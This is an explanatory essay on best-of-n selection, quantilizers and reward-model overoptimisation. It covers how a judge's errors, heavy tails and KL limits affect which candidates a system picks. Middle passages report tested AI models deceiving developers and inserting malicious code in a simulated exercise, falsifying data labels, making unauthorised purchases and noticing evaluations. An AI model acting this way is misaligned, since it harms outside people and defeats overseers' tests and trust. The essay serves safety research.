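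Restarting mattered a great deal, because divergence accumulated when each round continued from the previous round's model. A model that had overoptimised in the second round still had an average true quality at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new ratings. The experiments used small models and simulated raters, and a simulated rater can't be deceived in the way a person can. If the food bank's director believed the promise of matched gifts, rating more letters that contained it would only strengthen the error.

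Repeated training also tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so later selection has less to choose from. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. As fine-tuning went on, the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning, and the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains part of this. Reinforcement learning is more likely to reinforce correct solutions that were already common, and it raises their probability by more. A correct but unusual solution may never be sampled, and then the model can't learn from it.

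Repeated selection doesn't have to reduce diversity. *DIVE* (2025) compared an ordinary self-improvement loop with one that chose training examples partly for their variety. The second produced more diverse answers by six measures, and the gap grew with every round. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trained several copies of a model on different data and maintained both accuracy and diversity over the rounds.

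*Beneath the Diff* (2026) found a similar narrowing without retraining, in automated research loops where a model repeatedly edits code to improve a measured result. Because the model's input includes its earlier edits, it increasingly proposes the same kinds of change, and the narrowing was worse in a longer run. The paper argues that adding randomness to the proposals won't help, since it produces variations on the same few ideas, and that only a test kept outside the loop can undo edits that exploit the measurement.

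Whether such loops can improve indefinitely is the most contested empirical question in the field, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The survey describes a failure in which the same model generates and judges, so its confident mistakes get high scores and become more common. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the number of rounds matters less than whether the judge learns anything new between rounds.

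### One paragraph at a time, or the whole letter?

A system can also repeat selection within a single answer. It generates several versions of the first paragraph, keeps the best, and continues from there. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) did this with short blocks of text, using a model that scores unfinished answers. It needed up to ten times fewer candidates to reach the same reward as selecting among whole answers.

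A simplified example shows the saving. A letter has ten paragraphs, each with an even chance of being good. The best of four complete drafts has about 6.6 good paragraphs on average. If the system instead writes four versions of each paragraph and keeps the best, it still writes 40 paragraphs, but each one it keeps is good with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the letter has 9.4 good paragraphs on average. With complete drafts, the system would need about 1,000 for a 63% chance of finding one with all ten paragraphs good. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses cases where the reward is an average over independent parts, and shows that selection among whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer.

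The cap rises just as quickly. Choosing among four whole letters can make a particular letter at most four times as likely, but choosing among four versions of each of ten paragraphs can make it up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. Suppose that one paragraph in ten contains a slight exaggeration, which the judge always prefers. Selecting paragraph by paragraph raises the average number of exaggerated paragraphs from 1 to 3.4. That may be tolerable if each exaggeration does a little harm of its own, but less so if the serious harm comes from a letter in which all ten paragraphs are exaggerated. The probability of such a letter rises about 230,000-fold, from one in ten billion to about one in 43,000.

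*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a real system that selects after every 16 tokens. The KL divergence for the whole reply is at most 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block and at most 27.7 with 16, compared with at most 1.8 for best-of-16 over whole replies. Reward rose with the divergence, and smaller blocks raised the divergence limit further.

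Stepwise selection doesn't necessarily give a better trade-off between reward and divergence. For rewards that add up across independent parts, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that ideal selection has the same trade-off whether it is applied to each part or to the whole. Stepwise selection does save computing, so a designer can't rely on the computing needed to draw candidates to keep selection mild once the system chooses one paragraph at a time.

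## What has been built, and are its proposals still human-like?

In 2021 OpenAI built a system close to the original proposal. It imitated people doing a task, generated up to 64 attempts, and returned the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. Developers still generate several attempts and select one, but imitating people is now only the first stage of training the models that generate them.

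### An imitator with a web browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The browser was text-only. At each step the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and part of the current page, and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it had finished browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer based on the passages it had quoted. The researchers recorded about 6,000 sessions of people using a graphical version of the same browser, then created the base policy by training GPT-3 to predict those people's actions.

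To build the judge, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two model-written answers to the same question and said which was better. They then trained a copy of the imitator to predict these judgements. The judge gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. For a one-point difference, that chance is about 73%.

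The system then used best-of-n, with 4 candidates for the smallest version of GPT-3, 16 for a medium one and 64 for the largest. Each candidate was a complete session of browsing and answering, so selection happened once per question and its effect didn't compound across browsing commands.

People preferred the largest system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since you wouldn't expect a system that only imitates people to outperform them. They acknowledged that such a system still could, by making fewer random mistakes.

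They also tried using reinforcement learning to train the imitator to get high scores from the same judge, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. People preferred the result to the plain imitator 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. A system with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. The judge was trained mostly on answers from the imitator and from best-of-n, so it may have been less likely to overrate answers of that kind. Reinforcement learning also made the model's outputs less varied, so selection had less variety to choose from, and reinforcement learning and selection could both exploit the same mistakes in the judge.

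WebGPT's designers left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluation because it added so little, but reinforcement learning has since become central to how OpenAI trains models. Browsing has also become routine. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, reports that the model scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

### Where developers use selection now

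Some selection happens before a model reaches its users. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write that developers of leading models use best-of-n and similar methods throughout post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, and cite work by DeepSeek, among others. When the selected answers become training examples, they change the model, so selection can affect what users see even if the model generates only one answer for them.

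Selection can also happen while the user waits. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT users a "thinking-pro" setting, which runs the ordinary reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that the system pursues several lines of work at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. OpenAI also sells a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, but didn't explain how it works in the launch announcement.

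Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, describes a judge more clearly. Anthropic used it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each problem and discarded any that broke the tests visible in the project. An "internal scoring model" then picked one of the remaining attempts. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4% this way, compared with 72.5% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% instead of 72.7%. Each model solved roughly 35 more problems. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it drew or how it had trained the scoring model. The benchmark results also don't show that customers' answers come from the same procedure. Anthropic used a similar setting later that year for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2% without it.

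Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on ways to choose among parallel attempts. The system can take the most common answer, have another language model check the work, or use a learned scoring function.

These choices have different effects on rare harms. If a harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 samples, it will almost never be the most common one, so voting makes it rarer still. A scoring model that gives the harmful answer a high score can make it up to n times as likely. A model can also read all the attempts and write a new answer from them. The density cap then doesn't apply, because the final answer may be one that the proposer would never have written. In describing its Pro modes, OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how the system chooses among them or combines them.

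This matters for safety testing because OpenAI generally treats test results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the parallel setting could change the risk. In one test, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo the last step of internal coding tasks, and an automated monitor rated the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. About 0.01% reached level 3, which covers conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If a system drew 16 attempts and its judge picked such an attempt whenever there was one, the rate would be about 0.16%, but it would be close to zero if the judge always rejected them. Outsiders would need to know more about the judge to tell which figure is closer.

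### How far has the proposer moved?

The original argument for sampling from an imitator was that if people almost never do something terrible, an imitator of people, and a system that selects mildly among its proposals, will rarely do it either. The mathematics doesn't require an imitator, though. Huang and colleagues allow the base policy, which generates the proposals, to be any language model, including one that developers have already trained on human preferences.

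Reinforcement learning weakens that reason. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a browsing model able to fill in web forms could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite its own edit as a source. Even if no human demonstrator did this, reinforcement learning would probably encourage it once the model had done it by chance. WebGPT couldn't do this because its browser only let it send searches and follow existing links.

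KL divergence gives a rough measure of how far a system has moved from its base policy. Best-of-64 moves it at most 3.2 nats. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved a small language model more than 200 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n would need at least 10^87 candidates to go that far, so training can easily move a system much further from human text than any later selection does.

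But a large divergence needn't be harmful. Suppose a model opens its letters in 1,000 equally common ways, and training makes it always use the same one. That adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. A few dozen such habits of wording and layout could account for 200 nats without making the letters any worse. A result from a small model also doesn't show how far GPT-6 Astra has moved.

Repeated training also makes a model's proposals less human-like by reducing their variety. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often narrow a model's output to a few strategies. Each answer may still look like something a person would write, but 64 answers from the model will be much more alike than answers from 64 different people. If a successful strategy falls from 5% of samples to 0.05%, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 samples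 drops from 96% to 3%.

Models' departure from human text is easiest to see in the reasoning they write before they answer. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 was given a physics question with a strange formatting instruction, and its reasoning began, "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction". A person might scribble notes like these, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or the intermediate model GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers could generally follow it, although it contained more unclear phrases.

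Christiano's scheme for imitating people's reasons would have discouraged this, because it rewarded a model for reasons that sounded human. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. The training rewards results, so the reasoning can change into whatever form helps produce them. OpenAI also found that mentions of how the model would be graded or monitored became slightly more common in its reasoning as training went on, though this varied by task type.

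There is also some evidence of odd conduct, which matters more than odd prose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code as a contribution to one project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions first to gain their trust. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly.

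No real projects were involved. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions. Some human hackers carry out such attacks, but it's hard to imagine 12% of trusted employees doing so during an exercise.

These results don't prove that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because neither OpenAI nor the institute reported a comparison with the model before that training. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding tasks to models being too eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Rewarding completed tasks could plausibly teach both habits.

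### What the cap covers

A density cap limits how far selection moves a system from its proposer, but not how far the proposer has already moved from people. The density ratios for these two shifts multiply, as they do with an imperfect imitation. An imitator departs from people only through its errors, but a model trained by reinforcement learning also departs from them in whatever ways the reward has changed it.

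Suppose the food bank trains its proposer by rewarding letters that bring in more money within a week. The false promise to double every gift does this very well, so training raises its frequency from one letter in 10,000 to one in 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then send it half the time. That is ten times the proposer's rate, the most the cap allows, and 5,000 times the staff's rate.

The same arithmetic applies to the cybersecurity exercises. If a judge looked only at whether the task was solved, and so preferred the runs with attacks, best-of-10 would return an attack about 72% of the time under the vaguer instructions and about 4% of the time under the explicit ones.

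Training can also make the scoring model less reliable on the proposer's outputs. If developers train the proposer to score well on the same model they later use for selection, its proposals will already have shifted towards answers that the model overrates. This raises k, the average scoring error in Taylor's guarantee, before selection begins. Fresh ratings should help, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, but only with mistakes that the raters can spot.

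### Could a trained proposer be safer than an imitator?

One good reply to these worries is that the limit on average harm after selection is the proposer's average harm divided by q, however human-like the proposer is. People write lies and scams, and a model that imitates everyone on the internet will sometimes do the same. If training has made a model less harmful than this imitator, selecting from it should be safer at the same q.

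WebGPT offers some support for this. Nakano and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered in one test that you'd have seven years of bad luck, as a good imitator of the internet might. The largest WebGPT system answered that you might cut yourself. All three WebGPT systems gave true answers more often than any of the GPT-3 models they came from, and the largest did so 75% of the time. But WebGPT could also search the web, and it had learned from people told to use trustworthy sources. Some of the improvement may come from search or from imitating more careful people, and the test doesn't separate these effects from the effect of selection.

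OpenAI's newer results show how much training can change a model's behaviour. In simulated office work with deliberately confusing instructions, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave both models a simulated research task that tempted them to falsify data labels. Sol falsified them in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Both models have been through reinforcement learning, so that fact alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a proposer is. But OpenAI compared trained models only with each other, which leaves open whether either is safer than an imitator.

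A direct test would give the same tasks to a trained model and to a pretrained model prompted to imitate careful professionals. Both would use the same judge and the same number of candidates, and the testers would count harms that the judge can't detect. Since the imitator would probably fail at more of the tasks, the testers would also need to compare how much harm each system does at a given success rate. The test has to include the judge because a proposer whose individual samples look safer could be more dangerous after selection if the judge scores its remaining harmful proposals highly.

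Such a test would have to be large. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks, and its monitor gave none of the results the highest severity rating, which is for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor misses nothing, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such conduct on tasks like these is below about 1 in 18,000. Best-of-64 could still raise a rate that low to about 1 in 280.

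The tests also have to reflect how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of those coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer results at severity 3 than Sol. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, although a model may notice a test without writing that down. Apollo found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

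The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, quotes AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to imperial China's civil service exam: the cleverest candidate ever to sit it would probably write record-breaking essays on Confucian ethics, because predicting what an examiner wants is a skill. A proposer rewarded for pleasing its judges may have learned that skill too. A pure imitator has less reason to behave better when tested, because its training rewards only accurate predictions of what people do. But people behave better when they know someone is watching, and a good enough imitator would copy that.

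## What happens as the number of candidates grows?

Drawing more candidates raises the winner's expected score, whether people or models write them. The effect on true quality depends on the judge's mistakes, especially those near the top of its ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner has almost an even chance of coming from what the judge would rank as the top 1% of everything the proposer could write, so mistakes within that 1% can spoil the result even if the judge is right about the other 99%.

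### The winner's curse

Suppose the quality of the food bank's letters follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error that follows the same bell curve. The judge has no overall bias, since its errors average zero across all letters. But the top-scoring letter in a large batch usually has a positive error, so its score tends to be too high.

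Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. When both averages are zero, the expected quality of a letter with score s is

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any score is error. The best of 100 letters has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. Both averages grow slowly because, as Yu and colleagues note, the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve averages at most √(2 ln n).

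As n grows, both the overestimate and the quality of the chosen candidate increase. Every winning letter would do worse than the food bank expected, but the winner from 10,000 candidates would still be better than the winner from 100. Quality falls only if the errors behave differently than assumed here.

### Thin and heavy tails

Now suppose half the letters are good (worth 1) and half are poor (worth 0). The score is again quality plus an independent error. The table compares bell-curve errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has tails that shrink very slowly. About 3% of Cauchy errors are above 10, while bell-curve errors that large practically never happen.

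| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the winner is good, bell-curve errors | Chance that the winner is good, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 57% |
| 5 | 76% | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 61% |
| 100 | 94% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50.2% |

With bell-curve errors, a score of 4 comes from either a good letter with an error of 3 or a poor letter with an error of 4. The smaller error is 33 times as likely, so the letter is almost certainly good. With Cauchy errors, the judge is still useful for ordinary scores, but the best of 100 letters typically scores around 30. An error of 31 is only about 7% more likely than an error of 32, so a score of 32 is almost no evidence that the letter is good.

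*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for bounded quality and errors that don't depend on quality. As n grows, average quality approaches the best possible if the errors are thin-tailed, and returns to the base policy's average if they are heavy-tailed. In the intermediate case, where the probability of an error falls by a constant factor with each extra point, average quality levels off. In this example, it levels off at 73% if the factor is e (about 2.7).

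Heavy tails alone therefore waste the selection without making the letters worse than unselected ones. For that, the errors have to favour poor letters. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen even with bell curves. If the scores of wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread than those of right answers, the right answers win in small batches and the wrong ones in large batches. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

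n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose good letters score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and poor letters score 0 on average. If the poor letters' standard deviation is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.2, n* is about 270,000, and the food bank would probably never draw enough letters to notice the problem.

### How far best-of-n moves

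KL divergence gives a common scale for selection pressure. For best-of-n, we can calculate it without knowing anything about the letters. A candidate at percentile u of the ranking, written as a number between 0 and 1, becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely after selection. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. It is exact when scores vary continuously, so that candidates never tie and no single candidate has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as Wahi notes. For example, if the proposer can write only two letters, each half the time, best-of-64 almost always returns the better one, and the true divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, far below 3.17.

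Best-of-n also caps the density ratio at n. A KL limit alone doesn't, because KL divergence is an average, so a very rare kind of letter can still become common.

Heavy-tailed errors make this gap especially easy to exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high scores with no more true quality than the base model, despite a KL penalty. In the Cauchy example, about 3 letters in ten billion score above a billion. A policy that sends such a letter 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base policy, has a KL divergence of only 0.16 nats. Its letters are still good half the time, because good and poor letters are about equally common at such scores. With bell-curve errors, the same divergence would only allow a 1% chance of a score above about 6 or 7, and nearly all letters with such scores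 would be good.

A cap on the density ratio limits how much harm selection can add. A cap of 100 would keep those billion-point letters to about 3 in 100 million. But it wouldn't make the judge any better at recognising good letters, and whether selection does any good depends on the tails. Best-of-1,000 has a density ratio of at most 1,000 and still gains almost nothing in the table.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some real scoring models and found them consistent with thin-tailed error. They warn that future scores may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in the real world. A test can also fail to detect heavy tails. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one heavy-tailed error distribution was so close to a bell curve that quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back to average.

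### What experiments have found

The classic measurements date from 2022, when Gao and colleagues compared predicted approval with true quality over a huge range of n. This would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a large scoring model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. The base policy then generated answers, a small judge picked the best one, and the gold model graded it.

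The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the results for best-of-n:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the judge. The first term is the benefit of selection, and the second is the damage from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 20 candidates, it would fall back to the level of plain sampling at about 10,000 according to this curve.

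Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger judges and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges were hardly better than chance. A larger base policy gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given gain, so KL divergence isn't a suitable scale for comparing methods.

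The fall also rules out the bell-curve model of quality plus independent error as a full explanation, because quality never declines in that model. The gold model makes mistakes too, and any it shared with the small judges would count as quality in the experiment.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the judge, which the earlier work had left unclear. The gain grew roughly as

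√min(ln M, K),

where K is the KL divergence. This fitted their data closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. More selection helps until K reaches about ln M, and after that the judge doesn't know enough to justify it. Better data helps slowly too. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 12%.

Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln n − 1, the rule implies that developers can let n grow roughly as a power of M. It doesn't give an exact number for a particular judge, and it concerns average quality, so it could miss a rare disaster.

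Adding candidates can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on some problems. Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. With one 8-billion-parameter judge, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. In the subset where more candidates eventually hurt, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that 8,192 was the best setting, even though it made answers in that subset much worse.

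In about 71% of the cases Yano and colleagues checked, wrong answers had a lower average score than right ones but a wider spread, which is their condition for accuracy to eventually fall as candidates are added. Overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, presumably because in many cases it starts to fall only beyond that number, or because real scores don't follow bell curves that far into their tails.

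Gui and colleagues found few failures with fewer candidates. They tested 13 learned judges on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of judge and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One judge did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

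Small changes in what the judge reads can also move the peak. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues had a judge choose among 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the judge saw both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates with no clear decline afterwards. When it saw only the answer, the peak moved to 4, and accuracy was 6 points lower by 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did much less damage, so the missing question wasn't the whole cause, and the changed conversation format probably mattered as well.

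### Does quality turn only once?

Khalaf and colleagues conclude from a theorem that if true quality is bounded, its average either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. If quality can turn only once, a developer can raise n until it stops helping. The theorem applies to any selection method with a single setting, such as n, that meets two conditions, as best-of-n does. Raising the setting must favour each candidate over every candidate with a lower score, and the rate at which a candidate's probability of being selected changes, relative to its current value, must increase with its score.

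This leaves four possibilities. Quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline (which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward hacking"), or decline and then improve ("reward grokking"). For problems with right and wrong answers, going from one candidate to two helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n, quality depends on the answers at the top of the ranking, so a judge that helps with two candidates can still fail with many.

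However, the claim is too broad as stated, because boundedness isn't enough. Suppose letters are worthless below the 50th percentile of scores, good from the 50th to the 99th, worthless from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of a good letter changes direction twice, rising from 49% with one candidate to 93% with six, falling to 8% with 300, and rising to almost 100% with 100,000.

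Gui and colleagues prove the version that holds. If you plot average quality against score rank, the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than that plot. One more candidate matters only if it outscores the current best, and its chance of jumping past percentile u is

u^n × (1 − u).

This is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of each further draw depends mostly on the part of the ranking near that point, which moves up as n grows. If quality rises with rank and then falls, the curve for best-of-n can only do the same, and the best n is the first at which another candidate stops helping. It seems plausible that quality rises and then falls with rank for many judges, but designers have to check this.

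### Finding the right number

Khalaf and colleagues turned their theorem into a method called HedgeTune. It starts from a sample of answers whose scores and true quality the designers know. It converts the scores to percentiles, estimates how average quality changes with n, and finds the n at which the change is zero.

In one of their made-up examples, the quality of a candidate at percentile u is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled so that the best candidate has a quality of 1. Quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. A single random candidate has an average quality of 0.19. With best-of-n, average quality peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates and drops to 0.27 by 100. HedgeTune finds the peak at n = 12.5, which the designers would round to a whole number.

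The same method can tune gentler selection rules. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable amount. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, after reversing the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. At its best setting, it gave about 10% higher expected quality than ordinary best-of-n with 50 or more candidates. In more realistic tests, with small judges trained on noisy comparisons, tuning again avoided the decline in quality. When higher scores meant lower true quality throughout, the best setting was to ignore the scores and pick at random.

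Another of their rules, Best-of-Poisson, draws one candidate plus a random number of extras, taken from a Poisson distribution with average μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal policy with the same average score. It makes no candidate more than 1 + μ times as likely as in a single draw, and 1 + μ is also the average number of candidates drawn. But the trade-off concerns the score, so Best-of-Poisson can overoptimise like best-of-n, and it also needs tuning.

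HedgeTune needs measurements of true quality, which the designers lacked when they built the judge. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once against a stronger, more expensive judge, but this would not correct any mistakes the two judges share. The food bank could instead measure how much money each letter brings in over several years, but only for a limited number of letters.

The sample also has to be large enough to include the top of the ranking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a score that is accurate on typical candidates can still be inaccurate on the ones that typically win. As with the one-in-10,000 false promise, a flaw confined to the top of the ranking rarely affects the choice at n = 10 but can determine most choices at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a rising curve will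 keep rising beyond the number of candidates tested.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no quality measurements. After each new batch of candidates, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of right answers. If the lower curve is wider, the system estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. With the same 8-billion-parameter judge as before and a limit of 8,192 candidates, the rule raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6% in the subset that showed overoptimisation. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the system drew 28% fewer candidates.

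Even so, 8.6% is well below the 15.7% that the system achieved with 32 candidates. The rule also depends on right answers scoring higher on average. If the judge consistently overrated letters with a false promise, those letters would form the higher-scoring group, and the rule would treat them as good.

### Using several judges

Designers can also change the score itself. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several models into one judge by taking a weighted sum of their scores, which they call a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP). One of the models is the proposer, so the combined score can reflect how likely each candidate is under the proposer. If a model is wrong more often than chance, it can be given a negative weight, so that a high score from it counts against a candidate.

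The system calibrates the weights on 200 example questions. It generates candidates for each question, checks which are correct, and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the expected share of correct choices. Wang and colleagues describe HedgeTune as essentially a special case with one judge, where the proposer's weight stays fixed and the judge's can't be negative.

The tests of SLOP used school mathematics problems and four small language models. The models took turns proposing up to 200 answers, and all four scored the answers by the probability they assigned to the text. When Gemma-3-1B was the proposer, a single answer was correct 43.7% of the time. The best version of ordinary best-of-n averaged 59.4%, and choosing the answer with the highest SLOP score averaged 62.8%. Accuracy also tended to rise more steadily with n under SLOP. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, was the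 proposer, SLOP had no advantage, with 84.3% against 84.5% for best-of-n.

These are modest gains on easy problems, and the calibration needed correct answers. The experiment also doesn't test whether SLOP protects against a rare, high-scoring harm, which 200 examples would probably miss.

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In a simplified model by Wang and colleagues, m equally good judges whose errors have a correlation of η are worth as much as

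m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. If η is 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. The food bank would gain little by training ten judges on the same director's ratings, since all ten would probably learn to like letters about matched gifts.

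## Take the best-rated candidate, or any that is good enough?

If every available judge overrates the same letters, the food bank can still change what the system does with the scores. Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring letter. The system could instead accept the first letter that passes a fixed bar, pick at random from the top-scoring fraction, or pick at random with better odds for higher scores. With the same proposer and judge, these rules can differ greatly in how often a rare, overrated letter goes out.

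### Four ways to use the same scores

Each rule has its own density ratio at each percentile u (from 0 to 1) of the score ranking.

For best-of-n, the ratio is n·u^(n−1), which rises smoothly to n at the very top.

For a top-fraction rule, or quantilizer, the ratio is 1/q throughout the top fraction q and zero below it. To approximate this rule, the system draws N letters, ranks them, and returns a random one from the best qN. With q = 0.1 and ten draws, this is the same as best-of-10, and the average percentile is 90.9. The average rises to 94.6 with 100 draws and 95.0 with 1,000, the same as for the exact rule.

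Threshold acceptance draws letters one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold. If a share p of all letters would pass, each passing letter becomes 1/p times as likely to be returned as it was to be drawn. This gives the same distribution as a quantilizer with q = p, but the designers choose the threshold instead of p, which depends on the request.

Soft best-of-n draws n letters and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). A very small λ gives best-of-n, and a very large one gives an ordinary draw. As n grows with λ fixed, the result approaches a "tilted" distribution, in which each letter's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/λ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

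The table compares the rules. For the soft rule, it uses the percentile as the score and assumes a large number of candidates.

| Rule | Highest density ratio | Average percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 1.40 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 95.0 | 2.30 |
| Soft choice, λ = 0.1 | 10 | 90.0 | 1.30 |
| Fixed bar that 10% of letters pass | 10 | 95.0 | 2.30 |
| Fixed bar that 1 letter in 10,000 passes | 10,000 | 99.995 | 9.21 |

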